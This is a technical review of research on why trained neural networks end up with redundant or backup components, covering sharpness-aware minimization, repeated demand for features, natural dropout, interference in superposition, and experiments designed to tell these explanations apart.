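Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method designed to find flat solutions. At each step it moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. To a first approximation, this minimizes the loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient.

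*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained with and without sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). It measured feature rank, the number of principal components needed to capture 99% of the variation in a layer. In ResNet-18, a larger ρ, the size of SAM's weight perturbation, gave a lower rank, including in runs without weight decay. SAM also lowered the rank in most of the larger image models examined. It reduced the rank from 387 to 250 at the middle of one vision transformer, but raised it from 301 to 477 three quarters of the way through an MLP-Mixer.

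At a fixed width, lower rank means more linear redundancy, so this is some evidence that redundancy is linked to flatness. But in the simplest case, the extra redundancy came from dead units. A ReLU network with 100 hidden units learned from a teacher network with three, and SAM cut its feature rank from 19 to 4 (using a stricter threshold of 99.99%). At the largest ρ, only ten of the 100 units were active on at least one training example.

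Each step of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) includes a term that lowers the input sum of every active unit in proportion to its activation. The error gradient raises the input sums of units the network needs again, while those of other units can fall below zero on every example and stay there. The weights grew as this happened, so SAM was not acting as a hidden form of weight decay.

Dead units explain less of the fall in rank in deeper networks. In a version of ResNet-18, 77% of the units in the last block remained active under SAM at the largest ρ, compared with 100% under standard training. In a vision transformer, SAM did not reduce the number of active MLP units, and the fall in rank came mainly from the attention blocks. Those blocks may contain more duplication or represent fewer features.

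These experiments come closest to a direct test because they vary the pressure towards flatness and measure a form of redundancy. But they did not count copies or ablate components to see whether others could replace them. Doimo and colleagues tested whether groups of units could replace a whole layer, but they varied weight decay and training time, not flatness. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues also cite work by Na and colleagues suggesting that SAM makes networks easier to prune. We would expect this whether the removable components were copies or dead.

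## The same feature needed in many contexts and at several depths

According to the repeated-demand hypothesis, two components that look like copies in a test may each be necessary on other inputs. Inputs create a demand for a feature if the network makes errors on them without it. Different inputs can create separate demands for the same feature, and gradient descent can train a separate component to meet each demand. These components look redundant on inputs where more than one of them can supply the feature.

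Separate demands for the same feature may come from different contexts, each of which a different component learns to recognize. They may also come from different depths, because a layer can read what earlier layers have added to the residual stream but not what later layers will add. A method of analysis can also split a single feature into several apparent near-copies, which are not evidence of redundancy in the network.

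### Two heads with overlapping ranges

Suppose a network has to copy a name on every text. Head A recognizes when to do this in 40% of texts, head B does so in another 40%, and both do in the remaining 20%. The network gets a text right if at least one head copies the name. The table shows the share of texts it gets wrong after an ablation:

| Texts in the test | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
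|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shared 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All texts | 40% | 40% | 100% |

A researcher who tests only texts on which both heads work will conclude that the heads are fully redundant. Across all texts, removing either head causes errors on 40% of them. Head A works on 60% of texts and has a backup on only a third of those. Training uses all the texts, so the gradient maintains both heads.

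Overlapping contexts can also train a head to act as a backup, even though training without explicit noise cannot select for this directly. Suppose B is in a later layer than A, the heads' total contribution should be 1, and each head contributes 1 when it works alone. On the shared texts the total would be 2, so the gradient pushes it down. One solution is for B to subtract A's contribution from its own. B then contributes 1 where A is inactive and 0 where A is active, and the error is zero on every text. If an experimenter removes A, B fully compensates on the shared texts, because it learned to contribute 1 on ordinary texts where A was inactive.

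### Backup name movers on other text

Wang and colleagues suggested part of this hypothesis in a footnote to their study of GPT-2 small. They thought that stochastic gradient descent was unlikely to select for perfectly redundant modules, but that redundancy was more likely to appear in a test on only part of the training data. Their own test was very narrow, using sentences built from 15 templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects.

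They also ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, each followed by an exact repeat. In the second half, the model can predict the next token by looking back at the first half. Most of the name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers affected the logit of the correct next token, and the negative name movers lowered it. Many of the backups therefore affected the intact model's output on a task that contained no sentences about people.

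Rushing and Nanda observed that backups sometimes move names on more general text, which is closer to what the hypothesis predicts. They do not report how often this happens or on which texts, so it isn't clear whether these uses are frequent enough to explain why the heads exist. The backups also differ from one another. One of the eight seemed to follow the subjects of clauses, which could be useful in many sentences unlike those in the test. Dropout may also have contributed to the backups.

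### Two ways to detect a repeated name

GPT-2 small has two ways of detecting that "John" has occurred before. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in other texts, attend to the token after the first "John". The heads that steer the name movers away from "John" use the output of both groups.

The duplicate-token heads and the induction heads supply some of the same information, but neither group can replace the other. When Wang and colleagues ran their 26-head circuit with the model's other heads replaced by their average outputs, the logit difference was about 3.1. It fell to 0.60 without the three duplicate-token heads and to 0.97 without the four induction heads. If either group had been a full backup, removing the other would have done little damage.

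### Several sources for one recalled fact

Something similar happens when a model recalls a fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied Pythia-2.8b, a model from the family trained without dropout. They gave it 106 prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations between a subject and an attribute. Four mechanisms raised the logit of the correct answer:

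- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the names of many countries, regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLPs raise many possible answers to the question, much as relation heads do.

Leaving out some components that lowered the logit, subject heads supplied 18% of it, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%.

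This arrangement may arise because the same feature is useful in many contexts. Texts about the Colosseum often mention Italy, whatever the question, and texts containing "in the country of" usually continue with a country, whatever the subject. Gradient descent could train separate heads on each pattern, and both sets would raise the logit of "Italy" when the two cues occur together. Consistent with this, one of the subject heads still raises the logit of "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where the answer should be a country.

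These sources all promote the right answer, but they promote different wrong answers alongside it. Suppose a subject head adds 1 to the logits for "Italy" and "Rome", while a relation head adds 1 to the logits for "Italy" and "France". Together they give "Italy" 2 and each alternative 1. Without the relation head, "Italy" ties with "Rome", and without the subject head it ties with "France". An experimenter who measured only the logit for "Italy" would find that the two heads contribute equally, but the model ranks "Italy" first only when both are present.

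Chughtai and colleagues tested this by cutting each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits. The loss rose in every case, by 11% to 714% depending on the mechanism and relation. They left later components unchanged to prevent self-repair, so the test shows that every direct contribution matters, but not how much the model could compensate for losing one.

"Summing Up the Facts" doesn't establish why models recall facts by adding up evidence from several simple circuits, but speculates that this is easier than building one circuit that takes more steps. Its definition of an additive mechanism excludes identical components, so the result is not evidence of copies. The components' roles may also be less distinct in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, relation heads often favoured the correct answer, apparently because information about the subject had already reached the words they attend to.

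### Facts needed at two depths

The residual stream carries a feature to all later layers, so a network doesn't usually need to compute it again. But it may need to repeat a computation on input that becomes available only in a later layer.

A network completing "Barack's wife was born in" must first find Michelle and then look up her year of birth, so the second fact has to be available in a later layer than the first. To complete "The Olympics in the year Michelle was born were held in", the network has to look up the same year of birth before it can find where the Olympics were held. It may therefore need Michelle's year of birth in both lower and upper layers to answer both questions without writing out the intermediate step.

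Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this problem in an eight-layer transformer. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts in total. They trained the network on every fact individually and on two-step questions made from 95% of the facts, with about seven questions for each of those facts. The remaining 5% never appeared in a two-step question during training.

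The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new combinations of the familiar facts was only 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps, a delay known as grokking. On two-step questions made from the other 5% of facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

To find out why, the researchers swapped activations between questions and checked which swaps changed the answer. The layers up to layer 5 looked up the first fact and added the intermediate answer to the residual stream, and layers 5 to 8 looked up the second fact. The correct intermediate answer still appeared at layer 5 for facts never used in two-step training questions. The lower layers must therefore have stored those facts, and the failure came in the second lookup. Wang, Yue and colleagues conclude that the upper layers had stored a second copy of a fact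 only if training had used it as a second step.

This is good evidence for repeated demand, because all the facts were in the same network and differed mainly in how training had used them. However, the researchers inferred the second copy from the circuit and the failures rather than measuring it directly. They also don't report whether they used dropout.

In a second task, the network had to compare two entities, for example to decide which was younger. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so both can happen in the lower layers. The network apparently kept only one copy of each fact, and it could compare entities whose facts had never appeared in a comparison during training. So needing two facts was not enough to produce a second copy when both lookups could happen at the same depth.

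In another experiment on the two-step task, the researchers made the first four layers share their weights with the last four, so any fact stored in the lower layers was also stored in the upper layers. The network slowly learned to answer two-step questions about facts it had seen only on their own. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) cites a similar result by Kohli and colleagues for a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times.

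Sharing weights might also have helped by making both halves of the network represent entities in the same format. Storing facts at the right depth does not seem to be enough. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained different layers on different facts, so that the first fact a question needed was always in an earlier layer than the second. The model still could not combine the invented facts. If each fact had a single copy at a random depth and order were the only obstacle, the model should have answered about half of all two-step questions correctly even without this arrangement.

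Evidence from the size of networks supports the idea of two copies. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) measured how the amount a transformer can learn about two-step questions grows with its size. The results suggested that the transformer had to learn each fact twice to answer directly, but only once if it wrote out the intermediate step. Writing the step as text makes it available to the first layer again, so one copy is enough. However, they found no evidence of the two copies when they trained classifiers to look for them in the network's activations.

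Experiments have also varied how many two-step training examples use each fact. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that with more of these examples, the network learned to combine familiar facts sooner. With 18 per fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* reports that doubling the number from two to four per fact made its baseline models more accurate on familiar facts, but not on facts that had never appeared in two-step training questions. These experiments measured accuracy rather than the number of copies of a feature, so they don't show whether more contexts lead to more copies.

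If a network stores a fact at two depths, the copies can look redundant on one question but not on another. The network might complete "Michelle was born in" using either copy, so it could rely on the upper one if an experimenter removed the lower. But if a two-step question requires looking up Michelle's year of birth in the second step, the network can use only the upper copy.

Depth could also help explain the backup name movers. A head can copy the right name only after earlier layers have identified it. If this takes more layers in some texts than in others, the network needs name movers in later layers for those texts, and these heads could also copy the name in easier texts. This is only a conjecture, but it would explain why similar heads form in different layers, which stochastic collapse cannot do.

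### Would one shared component be cheaper?

One objection is that weight decay ought to favour a single component serving every context, since it would need fewer weights. This applies especially to attention heads, because a second head needs its own query and key matrices.

The persistence of duplicate units is usually explained by the fact that gradient descent makes small local improvements and has no step that merges two components. Suppose unit A serves one context and unit B another, and each unit has one incoming weight per context and one outgoing weight. A starts with incoming weights of 1 and 0, B with 0 and 1, and both have outgoing weights of 1, so the squared weights sum to 4. A single unit with both incoming weights at 0.84 and an outgoing weight of 1.19 could serve both contexts, and its squared weights would sum to only 2.83. But the network already has zero error in both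 contexts, so the gradient is zero and plain gradient descent doesn't move towards the solution with the lower sum.

Weight decay reduces the penalty by making the two specialized units identical, rather than by removing one as the objection assumes. It keeps the output slightly too low in both contexts. Because A's outgoing weight is already 1, the resulting error pushes up A's unused incoming weight, and the same happens to B. Both units gradually come to respond in both contexts. Each ends up with incoming weights of 0.59 and an outgoing weight of 0.84, and the squared weights of the two units again sum to 2.83.

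This calculation may not apply to attention heads. A head's response to a context depends on the product of its query and key weights. If both are close to zero for a context, the gradient on each is also close to zero, so the head may take a very long time to learn that context or never learn it. Two specialized heads could therefore stay separate for longer than two simple units.

Training on two-step questions shows that gradient descent can sometimes reach a more compact solution, even one far from where it started. With nine two-step questions for each familiar fact, memorizing every answer separately would mean storing about 382,000 items, including the 40,000 original facts. Storing each fact twice takes at most 80,000, so duplication saves space in this case. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that the network memorized first and switched to the two-copy solution later, and that stronger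 weight decay made it switch sooner.

However, training doesn't always find the more efficient solution. Johnston and colleagues were able to trap very small models in a state where they memorized each two-step answer separately, although they would have performed better by combining facts. The lack of a merging step is therefore an obstacle in some networks, but it doesn't guarantee that separate components supplying the same feature will last.

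### Near-copies produced by the method of analysis

Some apparent copies come from the tools used to find features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to describe another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. A common version penalizes the total strength of the directions it uses.

Suppose one component of the original network represents "this is a name" as a direction of strength 1. Other components add a direction of strength 0.3 for emails or a different one for novels, and all three directions are at right angles to each other. For a name in an email, the autoencoder could use separate entries for "name" and "email", with a penalty of 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, or one combined entry for "name in an email", with a penalty of √(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04. The penalty is lower for the combined entry, and the same is true of a combined entry for "name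 in a novel".

The dictionary now contains two name features with a cosine similarity of about 0.92, although the network computes the feature only once. Researchers call this feature splitting. A larger dictionary can split features further, so the number of near-copies can grow while the network stays the same. Ablating the network's one name component would remove most of both dictionary features, but if two components each computed the feature, both would have to be ablated.

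## Disturbances inside the network: changing components and interfering features

Dropout makes copies of a feature useful because it disturbs the network during training. Training without dropout may involve other disturbances. One proposal is that weight updates sometimes break a component, and a network with backups then does better. Another is that features sharing neurons interfere with each other, and that spreading a feature over several neurons averages out the interference.

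### The natural dropout conjecture

The "natural dropout" conjecture of McGrath and colleagues assumes that components stop working during training, that this happens often enough to matter, and that gradient descent can build protection against failures that have not happened yet.

There is good evidence that components stop doing what they did earlier in training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed attention heads in the Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160m, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this function, and a head in layer 11 gained it at the same time.

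The model's performance on the tasks and its method both stayed stable through these changes. On the sentences about Mary and John, name movers and copy suppression heads still accounted for over 70% of the performance at the checkpoints tested, even though the individual heads changed. Tigges and colleagues consider it plausible that self-repair helps keep performance stable but did not test this.

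A head may stop copying names without having failed, because a second head has started copying them. All heads that write to the residual stream receive much the same error signal, so the second head leaves less error to maintain the first, which may then drift towards another function. Natural dropout requires the opposite order, in which the first head fails before the second replaces it. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, which may be too far apart to show which change came first or to catch a failure that lasted only a few steps.

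### How often components fail

Pythia processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the name mover in layer 4 worked for roughly 12,400 steps before it stopped. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 would have switched it off on about 1,240 of those steps. A single failure in that time favors keeping a backup much less strongly than dropout would.

Components may have failed briefly between checkpoints, but an ordinary noisy update is unlikely to remove one entirely. In the earlier example of two-weight paths, a label error of 0.5 multiplied every weight by 0.95. That would reduce a single path's contribution only from 1 to about 0.9, whereas dropout would reduce it to zero.

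A copy would not help against this disturbance either, because copies protect a network only against failures that affect one copy but not the other. If two paths contribute 0.5 each, the same update reduces both to about 0.45, and the total is again 0.9.

Tigges and colleagues also found that the set of components doing a task tended to be more stable in larger models. If failures were the main cause of backups, larger models should have fewer backups, other things being equal. They did not measure self-repair, so their results can't show whether this is true.

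### Whether gradient descent can prepare for a failure

The weakest premise is that training can protect against failures in advance. Without dropout, the gradient before a failure reflects only the intact network's loss. Suppose path A contributes 0.99 of the signal and path B contributes 0.01. The total is 1 and every gradient is zero, so training does not strengthen path B, however badly the network would perform without path A.

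Gradient descent responds after a component fails, but it may replace that component without creating a spare. If an update sets both of path A's weights to zero, their gradients are also zero, so they stay at zero. Path B then grows until it contributes the whole signal, and the network again depends on a single path.

A partial failure can leave more redundancy behind. Suppose an update sets only one of path A's weights to zero. The other is still about 1, so path A recovers quickly, but path B grows a little in the meantime. With small steps, path B's share rises from 1% to about 4% by the time the total returns to 1. If the same weight failed twice more, the share would rise to about 11% and then 22%. Repeated failures could therefore build up a copy even if the gradients don't reflect the risk of future failures.

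A later head could become a backup similarly, by learning to copy names while an earlier name mover is broken. Once the earlier head recovers, the later one could learn to reduce its output, as heads with overlapping contexts can. But its ability to copy names has to last until the next failure. With a learning rate of 0.0006 and a weight decay of 0.1, AdamW takes about 11,600 steps to halve a weight that receives no gradient. Copying depends on the product of two matrices, so its strength would fall to a quarter over those steps, a period slightly shorter than the working life of Pythia's name mover. Failures would have to be much more frequent to preserve such a backup, unless the head was also useful on ordinary text. In that case, its ordinary use would explain its survival, and natural dropout would not be needed as an explanation.

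In another version of the conjecture, training might spend more time in arrangements with backups if failures disrupt those arrangements less than ones without backups. Noise can bias training in this way, as it does when it makes neurons identical, but no one has shown that the failure of whole components has this effect.

### Interference as internal noise

Gradient descent can respond to interference without foresight because interference happens in the intact network. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. Suppose the directions for "name" and "email" have a cosine similarity of 0.1. When the email feature is active with strength 1, it adds 0.1 to the reading for "name", even if the text contains no name. If 16 such features are active and their effects have random signs, the typical error is 0.1 × √16 = 0.4.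 This error affects the loss on ordinary training texts, so gradient descent can act to reduce it.

One way to reduce it is to read the same feature from several neurons. If n neurons have independent errors of typical size σ, the variance of their average is σ²/n, so its typical error is

σ/√n.

Four neurons halve the error, from 0.4 to 0.2, and sixteen reduce it to 0.1.

The errors have to be independent, so exact clones would not help. If different neurons' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four neurons reduce the typical error only to 0.79σ, and no number can reduce it below 0.71σ. Interference therefore favours neurons that share one feature but differ in the other features they respond to.

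### Averaging in hand-built networks

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues designed a network that uses averaging in this way. Each input feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and only a few are present at a time. For every pair of features, the network detects whether both are present. A simple solution uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

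The network needs far fewer neurons when the number of features is large. Each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, adds them up and subtracts 1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are present. The network detects whether features a and b are both present by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that have both as inputs.

Suppose ten neurons read both a and b, and the input contains a and c but not b. If one of the ten also reads c, it outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, as if b were present. The other nine output 0, so the average of the ten outputs is only 0.1. Hänni and colleagues proved that the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the layer's width.

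The ten neurons all help detect the pair a and b, but they are not copies, because each also helps detect many other pairs. Removing one weakens the signal for a and b by a tenth, and as with clones, there is no self-repair.

### Why more copies may not reduce the typical error

σ is fixed in the formula σ/√n, but if every feature uses more neurons, every neuron has to carry more features, and σ rises. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, calculated the result for a large network that contains many small circuits. They copied each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network, and allowed any two circuit neurons to share at most one large-network neuron.

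The following table applies their formulas to a pool of 1,000 neurons:

| Copies of each circuit neuron | Chance that two overlap | Interference if they overlap | Average squared interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.001 |

More copies make overlaps more frequent but less harmful, so the average interference stays exactly the same. Copies help in the worst case, where interference from another circuit falls from 1 to 0.1. A network could still reduce the typical error for a few important features by spreading only those across copies, but this would increase the error for the other features.

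Making more copies also reduces the number of circuits that can fit. If no two circuit neurons may share more than one neuron in the pool, a pool of 1,000 neurons can hold at most 49,950 circuit neurons with five copies each, but only 11,100 with ten. This limit mattered in a later construction, *Rotations in Superposition*, which spread one of its signals over six pairs of neurons and whose allocation method could not add more pairs without breaking the sharing rule.

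Linsefors and Bushnaq also describe a preliminary experiment that suggests interference may make circuits spread across fewer neurons. When Linsefors trained small networks with one computational layer, each circuit used more than a few neurons. When she added noise to the inputs, to imitate interference from earlier layers, each circuit used only a small share of the neurons. Their explanation is that any connection that carries signal also carries noise. The work was unfinished, and Linsefors thinks the squared-error loss she used was probably the wrong one for encouraging superposition.

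### Whether trained networks compute this way

The constructions show what a network could do, but a trained network may work differently. *Compressed Computation* (2025) examined a small network trained on a version of the pairs task. For any two inputs, its neurons fell into four classes by how they responded, and a weighted sum of the classes approximated the right answer. Like the hand-built network, it spread the computation over many neurons, but it did not use random subsets of them.

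In another test, a network with 50 neurons must compute 100 features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute over whether networks trained with squared error compute these features in superposition or mostly exploit a term that mixes them. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports clearer evidence of superposition when the training loss uses the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily.

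Suppose a network can either compute half the features perfectly and make an error of 1 on the rest, or make an error of 0.75 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 for the first solution and 0.56 for the second, so squared error favours computing only half the features. The average fourth power of the error is 0.5 for the first and 0.32 for the second, so a fourth-power loss favours sharing neurons among all the features. Language models train with a different loss, so the result doesn't show which solution they learn.

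### Error correction and self-repair

Interference could also produce something that looks like self-repair. Errors grow as they pass through many layers, so Hänni and colleagues added layers that clean up the signal. Suppose such a layer outputs 0 for any signal below 0.25 and 1 for any signal above 0.75, and rises linearly in between. If an ablation reduces a signal from 1 to 0.8, the layer restores it to 1, but if the ablation reduces it to 0.4, the layer lowers it further, to 0.3.

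Some evidence suggests that language models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which small changes to the activations barely affected the output, though they call this weak evidence. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence for a more specific prediction, that a model responds differently to disturbances along its feature directions than to disturbances in other directions.

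However, this kind of correction should restore small losses fully and large ones hardly at all, which does not fit the best-measured cases of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation was roughly proportional to the direct effect, and the later units that Ahmad and colleagues studied responded almost linearly as the signal weakened. Error correction may be common in language models without being the main cause of these responses.

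### Copies and superposition compete for space

If copies use up the space that superposition needs, a network under pressure to make copies should represent fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* using dropout, which pushes networks to make copies. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on three tasks, each of which was to tell whether four particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones.

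They used sparse autoencoders to find features and calculated each feature's share of the total activation, pᵢ. They then computed the number of effective features as e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Four equally strong features count as 4, while four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 2.6.

As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. The fall was sharp in narrow networks and smaller in wide ones, as expected if copies and features compete for limited space. Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout makes each feature occupy more neurons, which leaves room for fewer features.

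Bereska and colleagues call the result exploratory. Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so the networks may just have learned less. The feature count also depends on the autoencoder, which can split one feature into several or merge several into one, so they recommend using the count only for comparisons. Their explanation is about how many neurons carry each feature, which the count doesn't measure.

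*Superposition and Dropout*, an earlier experiment, partly addresses the problem with accuracy. It trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. With two dimensions and features that were rarely active, a network without dropout represented all five features, while one with dropout never did. Dropout also hurt performance, but when training without dropout was stopped at an equally poor level of performance, the network still had much more superposition. However, when features were often active and differed in importance, dropout seemed to encourage a little superposition.

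Both experiments support a trade-off between copies and superposition, but neither shows that interference creates copies in networks trained without dropout. If anything, the trade-off counts against that idea, because interference is worst when many features compete for space, which is also when there is the least room for copies.

### How to test the interference hypothesis

McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as a possible alternative to natural dropout but don't test it. One could test it by training small networks without dropout on synthetic features, keeping the width and the main task fixed while varying how many other features are active at once. As that number rises, the main feature should spread over more neurons if interference causes copying, but over fewer if competition for space matters more.

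The networks would need at least two computational layers, because Linsefors and Bushnaq found that the largest errors appear only from the second layer onwards. The experimenter would also need to ablate some of the neurons carrying the main feature and check whether neurons in later layers changed their output. Without this step, the results could explain features spread across a layer but not the Hydra effect. A control network with a separate dimension for every feature would show how much copying occurs without interference.

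## Experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart

Researchers can test a proposed cause by removing it from training and checking whether the redundancy disappears. If the redundancy remains, the removed cause may still have contributed to it, because another cause can be enough to produce the same copies.

Suppose ordinary training, which includes weight decay and minibatch noise, leaves 40% of a layer's units redundant. There are at least four possible explanations. The table shows how much redundancy each one predicts if an experimenter trains the network with neither cause, one of them, or both:

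| Explanation | Neither | Decay only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cause is enough | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Only noise matters | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Both causes are needed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Only decay matters | 0% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

Switching off only weight decay compares training with both decay and noise to training with noise alone. If the redundancy stays at 40%, decay may have no effect, or noise may be masking its effect. If the redundancy falls to zero, decay may produce the copies on its own or only in combination with noise. Training with both, with each alone, and with neither distinguishes these explanations.

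A cause is necessary if redundancy never appears without it, and sufficient if it produces redundancy when the other causes are absent. Two causes are each sufficient but not necessary if either alone produces redundancy, and each necessary but not sufficient if redundancy requires both. A contributing cause increases redundancy in at least one combination of causes, but may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

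Whether a factor is necessary or sufficient depends on the kind of network and the kind of redundancy. Weight decay was necessary for interchangeable groups of units in the two CIFAR-10 networks that Doimo and colleagues retrained without it. But all their networks also had minibatch noise, so weight decay may not be sufficient without that noise. Joudaki and colleagues found duplicate units in networks trained without weight decay, so it is not necessary for every kind of copy. The Hydra effect shows that dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although dropout may contribute.

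### What each hypothesis predicts

For each hypothesis, the table lists a setting that an experimenter could change to test it. The last column gives an existing experiment similar to that test, though there may be others.

| Hypothesis | Change | Predicted result | Kind of redundancy | Existing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus units | Widen the layers | More redundant units | Linearly redundant units | Casper and colleagues tested this in image classifiers |
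| Small initial weights | Shrink the initial weights | More units point the same way | Clones and near-clones | Maennel and colleagues tested this in shallow networks |
| Residual stream | Remove residual connections | Fewer layers share a function | Similar components in different layers | Veit and colleagues compared networks of very different depths |
| Weight decay | Set it to zero | Units keep more of their initial differences | Interchangeable groups of units | Doimo and colleagues tested this, always with minibatch noise |
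| Minibatch noise | Use all the data at every step | Fewer neurons have nearly equal weights | Near-clones | Chen and colleagues varied batch size, always with weight decay |
| Flat regions | Add a sharpness penalty | Deep paths share a signal more evenly | Copies that split a signal | Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues measured rank but did not count copies |
| Repeated demand | Require a feature in more contexts or at more depths | More components have overlapping uses | Backup components | Wang, Yue and colleagues inferred second copies of facts |
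| Interference | Make more features active at once | The main feature spreads over more neurons | Partial copies with different errors | Bereska and colleagues varied dropout instead of interference |
| Natural dropout | Break components more often | More backups form | Backup components | Tigges and colleagues tracked heads but did not measure repair |

Full-batch training removes minibatch noise but not the effects of the learning rate. A separate experiment should therefore compare full-batch training at a low and a high learning rate. If neurons merge at the high rate, the learning rate alone can produce copies.

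### Pairs that predict opposite results

Weight decay and a preference for flat solutions should have opposite effects on the split between deep paths. Suppose two three-weight paths contribute 0.7 and 0.3. With exact gradients, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the stronger path's share should rise from 70% to 80% in about 11,000 steps. Replacing weight decay with label noise, which favours flat solutions, should move the paths towards an even split. Two-weight paths can serve as a control, because neither weight decay nor label noise should affect their split.

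Comparing the weights and responses of redundant features could distinguish the minibatch-noise hypothesis from the repeated-demand hypothesis. Neurons merged by noise should have nearly equal weights and respond alike on every input, whereas components trained by different contexts should have different weights and overlap on only some inputs.

However, weight decay can hide this difference. In the earlier example of two units that served different contexts, it gradually made their weights identical. The distance between them fell from 1 to zero on the scale that Chen and colleagues use. An experimenter who saw only the finished network could mistake them for neurons that noise had merged. The comparison therefore needs runs without weight decay, or checkpoints from early in training.

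The surplus-unit and interference hypotheses can also predict opposite effects of widening a layer. A wider layer has more spare units, which should allow more copies of each feature. But if the number of features stays the same, a wider layer also has less interference, so there is less error for copies to average out.

### Measures to fix in advance

Redundancy has several meanings, so an experimenter could try many measures and report whichever one changed. Choosing the measures and thresholds before training would prevent this. Three measures would cover most of the hypotheses.

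The first measure is the distance between two neurons' weights, with pairs below 0.1 counted as near-clones. Silent units should be counted separately because they are also close to one another. ReLU units should be rescaled so that their incoming and outgoing weights have equal size. Otherwise, a unit with weights of 1 and 1 would be at a distance of 0.4 from an equivalent unit with weights of 2 and 0.5.

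The second measure is linear predictability. Doimo and colleagues report it as R², the share of a layer's variation that a random group of its units explains, together with the average correlation between the remaining errors. To compare layers of different widths, an experimenter should use the same number of predicting units in each and calculate R² on held-out inputs. R² before training also matters, because 512 random units that receive the same 64 numbers are already partly predictable from one another.

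The third measure compares joint ablation with single ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the name task in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

A large joint effect does not prove that one component took over from another. The table applies the test to the earlier examples of a suppressor, a stand-in and two clones that contribute 0.5 each. Positive numbers are falls in the output:

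| | Suppressor | Stand-in | Two clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove component 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Remove component 2 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remove both | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint effect minus the sum of single effects | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Growth in the size of component 2's effect once component 1 is gone | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The excess joint effect is 0.7 for both the suppressor and the stand-in. They can be distinguished by the last row, because removing component 1 makes the stand-in more important and the suppressor less important. Neither calculation detects the clones, so the experiment also needs the weight distance.

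Gong and colleagues rank heads by a similar measure of growth. A known backup ranked above another head chosen at random about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based only on the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is no better than chance. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

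The calculation should use logits rather than the loss. Suppose the two clones each contribute 0.5 to a target output of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Removing one clone raises the loss from 0 to 0.125, and removing both raises it to 0.5. The joint increase is twice the sum of the individual increases, even though neither clone changes its output when the other is removed.

Normalization can also produce an excess joint effect, so the scale should stay at its value from the intact run. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, use a fixed scale to divide the repair into three parts:

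fall in output = direct effect removed − released suppression − backup response − effect of rescaling.

They applied this to the name task in six Pythia models, adjusting the comparison so that each model lost 0.5 logits of direct effect. The 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55 logits, so its output slightly improved, while the 12-billion-parameter model repaired only about 0.12. Equal damage matters because the ten most important heads contribute different amounts in different models. Ablating with zero or an average does not guarantee equal damage, since Ahmad and colleagues show that it removes different amounts of the signal on different prompts.

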